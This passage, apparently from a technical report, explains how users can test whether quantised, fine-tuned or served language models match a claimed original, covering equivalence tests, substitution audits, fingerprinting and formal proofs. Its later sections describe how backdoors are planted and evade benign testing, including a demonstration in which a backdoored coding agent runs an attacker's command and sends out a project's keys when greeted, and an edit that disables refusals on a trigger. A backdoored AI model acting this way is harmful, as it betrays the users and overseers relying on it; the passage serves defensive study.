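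Five of the claims came with too little information to assess. For the other 11, Singh estimated churn from the public comparisons and checked whether the evaluation had enough items for a 2-point margin. Ten did, but the paper that introduced GPTQ used 1,838 items when the formula required 2,010. It would have passed if the churn estimate had been slightly lower. The corrected formula would require more items, so some of the ten might fall short. The audit gives little reason to think that these claims are false, and its clearest finding is that readers have no way to check them.

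### When the better method depends on the calibration sample

People choosing between two quantised files are comparing especially similar models. Singh tested such choices with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, two benchmarks (MMLU and GSM8K) and five random calibration samples from the same collection of web text. Singh quantised every model with both GPTQ and AWQ on each sample, so the two methods always used the same data.

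In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, which of the two methods scored higher depended on the calibration sample. Churn between the methods was typically 12.7 times the gap in accuracy. The evidence is stronger for MMLU, where changing the sample moved the scores by much more than the test's margin of error. On GSM8K, three of the four gaps were too small to detect with 1,000 problems. A user who chooses between two 4-bit downloads because one scores half a point higher may therefore be choosing a lucky calibration sample.

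Scoring software can have an even larger effect. In one of Singh's trials, applying a different rule for extracting the final answer from the same model output raised a GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. A score from a model card is therefore a poor baseline, and the user should run both models with the same software and settings.

Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should do five things:

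1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the change in accuracy.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the result for every item.

A user who has both models can follow the same steps, which also work for claims narrower than full equivalence. For example, a Spanish steering vector is supposed to change the model's answers, but its user could still test whether mathematics scores stay within 2 points of the original model's.

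### Comparing everything a model might write

The tests so far need a right answer for each item, but tasks like writing a letter or a summary don't have one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a test that compares the texts two models produce. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. The test checks whether both models produce these texts with the same probabilities.

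The tester first collects samples. In the main experiments, each model continued 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, about 10 times per snippet, generating up to 50 tokens each time.

The next step measures how similar two texts are, using a function called a string kernel. Gao and colleagues chose a simple one that counts the positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. For example, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" match at two of three positions. A kernel that only checked whether whole texts were identical would be useless with so few samples, because long texts almost never repeat word for word.

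The tester then combines the similarities into a single distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose that when asked for a colour, model A says "red" or "blue" equally often, while model B says "red" 90 per cent of the time and "blue" 10 per cent. If matching answers score 1 and others 0, the average similarity is 0.5 within A, 0.82 within B and 0.5 between them, so the MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. For two identical models it would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

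The tester can use a permutation test to estimate how large a distance noise alone could produce. The tester pools the texts from both models, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the models are the same, the original grouping is equivalent to another random split. The tester reports a difference if the original MMD is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to about 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues mostly estimated the noise by drawing more samples from the reference model, but found the same trends with permutations.

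The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave traces well outside its subject.

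The test had less power when the tester could see only characters, not tokens, as with most online services. It always distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from a 4-bit version and from models of other families, but it detected an 8-bit version only 7 per cent of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

This test starts by assuming that the models are the same, so a pass, like a non-significant McNemar result, doesn't show that they are. It also suits quantised files poorly, because rounding changes the probabilities and even a correctly made 4-bit copy will fail with enough samples. For such a copy, the user needs to test whether the change is small enough, which again requires a margin.

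### Substitution in online services

Gao and colleagues designed their test to check companies that run open models for customers, which can save money by secretly using a smaller or more compressed model. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models, for under a dollar per audit. They flagged 11 services as different from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They could not tell from the test why these services differed, and the results do not show what the same companies run in late 2026.

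Later studies found similar problems among resellers of model access. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 commercial gateways, which each offer many companies' models, and reported undisclosed model substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three unofficial resellers, each offering eight well-known models. Of these 24 services, 11 failed an identity check. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 per cent on a medical exam, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service.

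Tests can miss substitutions too. When Zhang and colleagues set up services whose true models they knew, Model Equality Testing missed 18.67 per cent of the substitutions. Substitutions are harder to detect when they affect only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing 20 per cent of the answers with those of an 8-bit version of the model reduced the test's power to roughly its false alarm rate.

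*API-TAIL* (2026) improves on this for auditors who have the claimed model's weights. The auditor calculates how improbable each answer is under those weights, adjusts the whole batch once for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that remain very improbable. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. But in one trial it never detected an older Qwen model of the same size at that rate of substitution.

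### Allowing honest variation

An honest provider may also change the system prompt, adjust how randomly the model picks tokens or switch off its step-by-step reasoning. These changes alter the output probabilities without changing the model itself. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that they badly affect tests that use a single reference. With reasoning switched off, Model Equality Testing rejected an honest Qwen3.5 27B service every time. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the test gets better at detecting a difference that is real but permitted.

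Tolerating larger differences does not work either, because some permitted settings changed the model's behaviour more than replacing it with a 4-bit copy did. CertClaim therefore begins with a list of six to nine authorised configurations, based on public information such as the model card. It is designed for coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs code. The auditor runs coding tasks on the genuine model in every configuration, then runs tasks of the same kind on the service. The auditor then compares how the agent works, how much text it produces and how it answers separate test prompts.

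For each authorised configuration g, the auditor combines this evidence into a p-value, p(g), which is small if the service does not look like the genuine model in that configuration. The auditor rejects the service only if

max p(g) ≤ 0.05

so every configuration has to fail. An honest service uses one of them, and the p-value for that one falls to 0.05 or below at most 5 per cent of the time. This limits false accusations to 5 per cent, provided that the list includes the configuration the provider really uses. Combining the evidence within each configuration also stops a substitute from passing because its working style matches one configuration and its answers to test prompts match another.

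Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models in 18 settings, which differed in the model, the agent software and the set of tasks. CertClaim kept false alarms within the limit in all 18 settings, and Model Equality Testing in only one. At a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, CertClaim detected an average of 97 per cent of audited substitutes. It was weakest on merged models, which average the claimed model's weights with those of a related model. It often missed blends of the coding model Devstral and its predecessor when the predecessor made up a quarter or less of the blend.

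The list of configurations also defines what counts as the same model. Lu and colleagues authorised official 8-bit versions of two of the models but treated 4-bit versions as substitutes. A user who wants a 4-bit file would need a different list, perhaps one that accepts any honest conversion of the developer's weights, regardless of the calibration text used.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

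Some identity checks need very little text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random number, colour, animal or city. Each task came in four languages, and most models answered each of the 40 questions 30 times. Models' "random" choices are biased, and the biases differ between models. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

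Bruckner compared the models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If M is the average of distributions P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The median distance, averaged over the questions, was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. A verifier accepts a claimed identity if the distance falls below a threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the check rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted the same percentage of impostors. With only eight of the 40 questions, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6 per cent. Collecting answers to all 40 questions cost about 21 cents per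 model.

The error rate in practice is probably higher than 7.3 per cent, because each genuine trial compared answers from the same mix of providers. When the same model ran at two different providers, the median distance rose to 0.227. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Some of these providers may have changed the model, but different software or permitted compression could also explain the gap. Most impostors in the trials were also unrelated models, whereas a dishonest provider would more likely use a closely related one.

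The method can also expose a relabelled model. Writer, an AI company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own, but Bruckner found that its distance from an open Qwen model was only 0.141, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. A user could run the same check on a downloaded model described as original. A poor match would not disprove a stated ancestry, because heavy further training can erase the resemblance. One model that NVIDIA derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

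*KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model using questions at the edge of its knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat the same wrong answers to such questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates in advance how many requests an audit will need.

### Testing files and testing a service

These comparisons are much easier for a user who has the files. The user can run both models with the same prompt, template and software, so a provider's hidden settings don't affect the results, and can read the probability of every possible next token directly. In the colour example, a single run can show that a model answers "red" 90 per cent of the time, while someone who can only query a service might need dozens of answers to estimate that figure. Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities provide stronger evidence than text alone, but many services do not reveal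 them.

Files also stay the same after the test, which the user can confirm later by comparing hashes. A service can change its model at any time or send only some requests to the advertised one, so a pass applies only to the period of the test, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the genuine model. Lu and colleagues found that a simple text classifier could spot at least 99.6 per cent of audits built from artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1 per cent of those built from real software issues.

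### The reference and the prompts

Every test in this section needs a trusted reference. Meta's weights can serve as the reference for a quantised copy of a Llama model. For a stranger's fine-tune, the only full-precision version may be the stranger's own, in which case neither a pass nor an exact rebuild gives any reason to trust the fine-tune. A user can compare the fine-tune with its base model, but the two are supposed to differ, and the test cannot separate the advertised changes from any others.

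The tester also has to choose the prompts, and the result applies only to prompts of that kind, as an average across them. With 3,000 MMLU questions, churn of 14 per cent and a 2-point margin, a copy can lose 26 more questions than it gains and still pass. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so an even selection would include about 53 questions on each, and the whole net loss could fall in one subject. If that subject were virology, and the original had answered nearly every virology question correctly, the copy would have lost about half its correct answers there. A user who cares about virology therefore has to test it separately, with enough questions for its own margin. MMLU questions can't reveal a fault that appears only with one unusual phrase, however many are used, unless some of them contain that phrase.

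## What mathematics can prove about equivalence

A statistical test covers only the kind of prompts it samples, but a proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Users would need such a proof to be certain that a bundle has no hidden effects. Researchers have proved several exact results about when a text and a vector, or two models, are equivalent, but how useful these results are depends on their conditions.

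### Replacing an instruction with a change to the weights

People often describe a steering vector or an adapter as having the same effect as a written instruction. This can be exactly true for one token at a time. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention step that gathers information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network that processes the result. Within a layer, an earlier instruction can affect the feed-forward network only by changing the attention step's output.

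Call this output a without the instruction and a + δ with it, and let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the network gives the same result for this token if the user leaves out the instruction and replaces W with

W + (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying the new matrix by a confirms this. Because aᵀa equals |a|², the product is Wa + Wδ, which is what W produces when the instruction is present. The added term has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Real layers also have a shortcut that carries the attention output around the feed-forward network, so an exact match there also requires an added vector.

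Suppose a has two numbers and W leaves its input unchanged. For one token, a is (1, 0) and the instruction adds (0, 2). The patch turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), just as the instruction does. For a second token, a is (0, 1) and the instruction adds (3, 0), but the first token's patch leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A patch has no effect on vectors at right angles to the a it was made for, so the second token needs its own patch.

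*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the designs of current models, including Gemma and Llama, and to all layers at once. The team tested it on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights. Without the prompt, the patched model generated the same tokens as the original model with it, and the scores it gave to possible next tokens were almost identical. However, the team had to calculate new weights for every token, and each calculation began by running the original model with the full prompt. A publisher cannot put such a patch in a file, because it doesn't exist until the user has typed the question.

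### What averaging loses

A publisher needs one patch that works for every token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, derive the best compromise from a set of examples. For the vector part, it is the average of the individual δs, which minimises the total squared error. This gives a theoretical reason for the mean-difference formula that people already use for steering vectors. For the matrix part, it is the matrix M that minimises

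Σᵢ |M aᵢ − W δᵢ|²

In the two-number example, the average δ is (1.5, 1), which is wrong for both tokens. A single 2 by 2 matrix gives the correct shift for both by mapping (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (3, 0). But that matrix must then shift a third token with a = (1, 1) by (3, 2). If the instruction would have shifted this token by (0, 1), no single matrix can be right for all three.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested averaged patches on the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3, computing most of them from 5 or 10 examples.

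| Task | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

Accuracy on the 32-entry dictionary also depended on how the team worded the questions. It fell from 91 to 42.7 per cent when they tried wordings that they had not used to compute the patch. A publisher who tests a patch only with the wordings used to compute it can therefore report a good score in good faith, while users who word their questions differently may get a much worse one.

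### Agreement at one internal state

Steering vectors act on the hidden state, so they can also change what the attention step does with a token. Zhu and Zhu worked out when a steering vector has exactly the same effect on attention as an extra word in the prompt (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). They consider one attention head, which computes a weighted average of values, one from each available token. A token's weight depends on how well its key matches a query computed from the current hidden state, h.

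An extra prompt token adds an item to this average, whereas steering changes an existing item. For the two outputs to match, it is enough that the steered token carries a blend of the old token's value and the prompt token's value, and receives as much attention as both together. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists if there is a direction z such that

W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h)ᵀ W_K z ≠ 0

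Here W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The condition means that moving the token along z changes how much attention it receives at state h without changing its value, so the steering vector can set the value and the amount of attention separately.

This vector depends on h, so a steering vector that matches the prompt's effect at one internal state may not match it at another. Suppose the only token available has the value 0, and the prompt would add a token with the value 10. At one state, the head divides its attention equally between them, so the output with the prompt is 5. A steering vector that changes the first token's value from 0 to 5 gives the same output. At another state, the head gives 90 per cent of its attention to the prompt token, so the output with the prompt is 9. The steered output is still 5, because without the prompt there is only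 one token to attend to.

The match survives some changes of state. In the example, it holds wherever the head would divide its attention equally. More generally, Zhu and Zhu show that the vector keeps working for any new state whose query differs from the original only in directions that keep the relevant attention weights in the same proportions. Outside that set, the error is at most a constant times the distance from it. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the measured error grew with this distance, as predicted, and also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

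The theorem applies to attention outputs at one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed. Zhu and Zhu do not address equivalence of the full model. No result here shows that a Spanish steering vector and the words "answer in Spanish" have the same effect on every question. The equivalence certificate in a steering bundle confirms only how the publisher computed the vector, not that it has the same effect as the words.

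### Proving that two networks stay close

A different branch of research compares two complete networks over a whole region of inputs. Two networks f₁ and f₂ are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| < ε for every x in X

The number ε is an equivalence margin that applies to every input rather than to an average. X might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount in each pixel. If brightness can take any value, there are infinitely many such images, so testing them one by one is impossible.

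*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that tries to prove ε-equivalence by calculating limits on what each layer can output. It handles networks built from ordinary matrix layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(0.9x), where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.1. The tool describes possible values with straight-edged shapes called zonotopes, which cannot match the bend in ReLU exactly, so it encloses the first output in the band 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25 and the second in 0.45x + 0.225 ± 0.225. Subtracting the second band from the first gives a difference between −0.5 and 0.55, because the calculation must allow for the two errors having opposite signs. With ε set to 0.2,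 the proof fails even though the networks are equivalent.

VeryDiff avoids this by also tracking the difference itself. Before the ReLU step, the difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. ReLU never makes a difference larger, so the limit stays at 0.1 and the proof succeeds. In a matrix layer with weights W and offsets b, the tool updates the difference with the formula

new difference = W₁ × (old difference) + (W₁ − W₂) × (values in the second network) + (b₁ − b₂)

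The limits stay tight when the two networks have similar weights. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this with two identical networks, for which the tracked difference is exactly zero throughout. If the final limit is larger than ε, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries again on each part.

Teuber and colleagues compared original networks with pruned versions, which have some weights or neurons removed to save computation. On one set of handwritten-digit tasks, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best general-purpose tool, α,β-CROWN. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

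### Why this does not reach language models

The networks in these tests are all far smaller than any useful language model. Each network in one standard group, for avoiding aircraft collisions, has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 600,000 times as many weights. The digit networks are larger than the collision-avoidance ones. None of the networks has an attention step.

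Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap. Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running both networks on it, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only moderately with network size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. coNP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and VeryDiff succeeds on many easier ones.

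Closeness may also be the wrong thing to prove, because users care which token a model chooses, and two models with almost equal scores can choose differently. If one model gives "yes" 0.51 and "no" 0.49, and the other gives the reverse, their scores for each token differ by only 0.02 but their answers are opposite. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking whether two models always make the same choice is also coNP-complete, and found that tracking the differences between the models did not help with this check.

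Their alternative requires the two networks to make the same choice only where the original is confident. At 90 per cent confidence or more, the original's top score leads every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so small differences between the networks' scores cannot change the choice. On networks that classify particle collisions for CERN, VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. For a language model, this guarantee would leave out a lot of ordinary writing, because several next words are often reasonable and none has a probability near 90 per cent.

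Proofs about full-sized language models become possible if they cover a finite list of inputs instead of a whole region. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) identifies weights that someone can remove or reverse in sign, in any permitted combination, without changing any prediction on a declared list of inputs. The proof uses the predicted token's scoring lead over the other tokens, since the prediction stays the same unless the edits eliminate that lead.

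For text outside the list, they use a statistical bound from fresh samples. If none of n new texts reveals a changed prediction, then with confidence 1 − η the share of texts with a change is at most

1 − η^(1/n)

With 1,000 texts and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.3 per cent. This could be reassuring for everyday use, but a backdoor that responds to one text in a billion is far below the bound. The bound also holds only if future texts come from the same source as the samples, and someone who knows a trigger can type it at will.

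### BlockCert: a proved formula with measured inputs

The word "certificate" can cover both proofs and measurements, so users have to look at what it contains. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, describes certificates for individual layers, or blocks, of a language model. Each one accompanies a re-implementation of a block and is a file with

- the model's name, the block's position and a description of the prompts
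- the largest and average error of the re-implemented block on those prompts
- the share of tokens for which the block's output, its attention masks and the model's loss are nearly or exactly the same as before
- SHA-256 hashes of the weights and other files
- a statement of whether the block meets the chosen thresholds.

Anyone with the files can run a program that compares the hashes and repeats every measurement. The thresholds allow some exceptions. In most of Andric's experiments, a block counted as certified if it closely reproduced at least 94 per cent of tokens.

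The mathematical proof concerns how errors accumulate from block to block. Suppose that block i has an error of at most εᵢ on every possible input, and that it can magnify a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most Lᵢ. Then the outputs of the original model F and the re-implemented model F̂ satisfy

|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ × (product of Lⱼ for all later blocks j)

If two blocks each have an error of 0.01, and the second magnifies the error it receives by a factor of 3, the total error is at most 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 = 0.04. Andric proved the formula in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so there is little reason to doubt it.

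However, the formula requires limits that hold for all inputs, and the values of εᵢ are measurements. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, they come from ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. Another input could produce a larger error, and Andric says that the certificates offer no guarantee for unseen inputs.

Even if the measured errors held everywhere, the resulting limit on the total error would be too loose to use. Andric calculated magnification limits of about 160,000 to 600,000 for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks. If all 21 blocks after the first had a limit of 160,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to more than 10^106. The largest difference Andric observed was 2.13.

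The experiment was also an easy case. The re-implemented blocks used the original weights, so any differences came from the software's arithmetic. The two versions had almost exactly the same perplexity, 253.1618, which is good evidence that the new software works but weak evidence of how the method would perform on a stranger's quantised or fine-tuned model, where the weights differ.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

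The difficulty so far has been proving that two good models are equivalent. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings a dishonest publisher can make a bad model that no practical test will expose. The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and backdoors that let someone with a secret key change the result for any input by altering that input slightly.

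Their two main theorems differ in what the tester can see.

| | Query access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can do | Run the model on any inputs | Also read all the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine networks), or a problem called sparse PCA is hard (ReLU networks) |
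| What no efficient tester can do | Find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions, so the first assumption is very mild. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

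The query theorem limits every behavioural comparison. A user without the key who ran the backdoored model and the original side by side would see zero churn, however many questions they tried. The user could still compare the files, which would differ, or notice something odd in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who inspects the weights.

The full-access theorem rules out inspection as well, but for a much narrower class of models. In these networks, the hidden layer keeps the random weights it starts with, and training sets only the final layer. The publisher can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that training followed the stated procedure would therefore also have to cover the source of the random numbers.

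Large language models are trained in every layer, so the full-access theorem does not apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive ordinary training. The theorem does not prove that a backdoor in a downloaded Llama fine-tune is undetectable, but no theorem guarantees that inspection will find one either.

### Hidden rules in language models

Later results for language models are more mixed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers publishers who plant a backdoor only by labeling training examples as triggers or as normal. The model has to learn the rule that separates the two.

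If this works with 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with another 1,000 can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored one does. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the publisher's model, and the backdoor won't work reliably. Kaneko proves that this holds for every rule, even one that involves a secret key.

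Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The backdoor's success rate and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was simple, but both stayed at chance level when the secret was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's result is of limited use to someone who has just downloaded a bundle. It concerns reconstructing a backdoor's activation rule from examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and a new user has no examples of inputs that do. Those examples might become available after an incident or a long search by specialists. The result doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists.

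A publisher can also avoid the dilemma by writing the backdoor directly into the weights instead of training it in. Kaneko points to a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this in language models. The user of a shared file usually can't tell which method the publisher used.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes be safe from a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can remove one by making several copies of the input, adding random noise to each, running the model on them and averaging the results.

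Suppose a model scores loan applications 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. It should reject every amount near €10,000, but a backdoor makes it approve amounts in a hidden band €10 wide. A user who does not know where the band is can still remove its effect by averaging the score over all amounts within €500 of the one requested. That range is €1,000 wide, so the band makes up at most 1 per cent of it. The average score is therefore at most 0.01, and the application is rejected.

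This works under two conditions. First, the noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor, so the user needs some idea of how large that change could be. A publisher who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change. Second, the correct answers must vary smoothly, because averaging blurs legitimate distinctions as well as those a backdoor introduces. If the bank had a genuine cut-off at €10,000, the averaged model would no longer apply it sharply to amounts within €500 of it.

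Neither condition fits text well. A trigger can be a whole phrase, which is not a small change, and replacing words at random would damage the question long before it reliably removed the phrase. Changing one word, such as "not", can also reverse the correct answer.

Some tasks allow an exact version of the same idea. Suppose the correct answer to x is 3x, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101, and a model is wrong on just one of the 101 possible inputs. The user picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so the chance that either one is the bad input is at most 2 in 101, even if x is that input. Repeating this and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The method works only because a known rule links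 the answer for x to the answers for other inputs, and ordinary questions have no such rule.

Training the downloaded model a little further, another common suggestion, is not guaranteed to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent version of similar size that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, does not change at all, so any backdoor would remain. A user would easily notice this extreme case because the training would have no effect.

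Users can also remove a backdoor hidden in a stranger's download without finding it, by discarding the download and either computing a steering vector from their own texts or quantising the developer's weights again. They can replace a stranger's fine-tune this way only if they can repeat the training.

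## Why tests on benign prompts miss targeted behaviour

The easiest way to check a downloaded bundle is to try it on ordinary prompts. This gives useful evidence about ordinary use, but even a long run of good answers is very weak evidence that the bundle has no backdoor, because ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger that would activate it.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of some kind of prompt. The chance that n independent prompts of that kind all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the limit

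p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. Eamaz and Soltanalian's bound on changed predictions is the same formula with the confidence level as a variable.

| Prompts without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
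| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Even if a user tries 1,000 prompts, more than most people ever will, and sees no failures, the model could still fail on 3,000 of every million requests. At that rate, someone who asks 20 questions a day would see a failure about every 17 days.

The bound assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. This could well happen when the fault is a false answer that sounds right, or insecure code that runs correctly.

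### Prompts that the sample never contains

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. If q is the share of a user's requests that contain a trigger, then

total failure rate = q × (failure rate with the trigger) + (1 − q) × (failure rate without it)

Tests on benign prompts measure how often the model fails when the trigger is absent. If very few test prompts contain the trigger, the model could fail every time it meets the trigger and its test results would still look the same as those of a model without the targeted behaviour.

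Suppose the trigger is a random sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵ such sequences, so a tester guessing at random would hit the trigger about once in 3 × 10²³ tries. At a million tries per second, that takes about 10 billion years. Increasing the number of benign prompts from 1,000 to a million lowers the upper bound on the rate of ordinary failures by a factor of a thousand, but the chance of hitting this trigger is still practically zero.

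Real backdoors often don't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested incomplete triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). In a small Gemma model, one token of a planted trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If any three of five tokens are enough, a random search still needs about 10¹³ tries. If one particular token is enough, it needs about 50,000, or under an hour and a half at ten prompts a second.

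A rare trigger is still a risk to the user, because an attacker who knows it can put it in an email, a web page or a code file that the model will read.

Other triggers are phrases that people do type. If one request in 10,000 contains the phrase, a test of 1,000 typical requests has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 requests, and the tester must still notice the triggered behaviour.

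Adversarial prompts, such as harmful requests and attempts to talk the model out of refusing, help because they test inputs that benign prompts don't cover. They work well against the altered steering bundles, which any harmful request triggers. But the 3/n limit from a test on harmful requests applies only to the kind tested. If a backdoor needs both a harmful request and a secret phrase, the model will refuse all the tester's harmful requests and appear safe.

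### Conditions in the prompt

A backdoored model can pass a small test made up of ordinary requests. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes an October 2026 demonstration using a modified version of Qwen2.5 7B inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model chose the right action for all 50 ordinary requests in the company's test. When the company added a short greeting as the trigger, the model ran the attacker's command in 50 out of 50 cases and sent the project's passwords and keys to an outside server.

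By the 3/n rule, the 50 ordinary requests rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. A test of 50,000 would have lowered that limit considerably but very probably still missed the backdoor. The command also fetched its instructions from a web address, so whoever controls that address could later change what the attack does without changing the model file or its hash.

Abliterated models have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery calls the removal of refusals the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them. Testing such a model with harmful prompts reveals little, since it is already described as complying with them.

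A second example is *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, presented at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. Yin, Han and colleagues edited the weights of three models so that a trigger would switch off refusals. They designed the edit to be inactive without the trigger, even on harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer on four sets of harmful prompts.

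| Prompt set | Original, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Misuse | 6.1% | 9.7% | 80.4% |
| DNA | 11.2% | 5.0% | 80.1% |
| DAN | 28.7% | 30.1% | 85.4% |

Without the trigger, the edited model did slightly worse than the original on three sets and better on the fourth. The averages over the four sets were 11.6 per cent for the original and 11.5 per cent for the edited model, so a user who ran them all on both models would find no overall loss of safety. Yin and colleagues also tested instruction following, school mathematics and truthfulness, and report that the edit preserved the model's general usefulness.

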